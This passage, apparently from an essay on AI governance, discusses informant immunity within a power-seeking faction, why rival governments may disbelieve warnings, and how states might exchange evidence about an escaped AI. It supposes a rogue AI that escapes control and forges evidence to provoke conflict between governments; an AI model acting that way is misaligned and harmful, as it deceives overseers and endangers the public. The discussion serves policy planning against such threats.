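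Immunity would let some guilty people go free, and a reward would tempt others to accuse a rival falsely. Investigators would face the same problem as the company with 54 suspects, except that the accusers would have something to gain. An authority outside the faction would also have to grant the immunity. If the faction controlled the government, a witness might have to flee abroad to get protection.

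Finally, rivals may disbelieve a true warning. Christiano's person on the street can't tell a rogue AI from an official power grab, and a foreign government might not be able to either. It might suspect that a warning was meant to make it switch off its best AI. In March 2024, the United States warned Russia that extremists planned to attack a large gathering in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen attacked a concert hall near the city and killed more than 140 people.

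Russia accepted an American warning in 2017, when a tip from the CIA helped it arrest people planning an attack in St Petersburg. Relations were better then, and the arrests let Russia confirm the tip for itself. Governments could try to make warnings about AI as easy to check. Their technical staff could agree in advance to exchange evidence such as server addresses, payment records and samples of an AI's messages, which the recipient could compare with its own records.

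If one government sent another evidence of an escaped AI, the evidence could reveal how the sender had found the AI, and might expose weaknesses in the sender's computers or secrets about its models. The recipient would also have to check whether an AI had forged the evidence to start a quarrel, and an escaped AI could use the time this took. The two governments would therefore have to decide before a crisis which secrets they would reveal and how much proof they would need to shut anything down.
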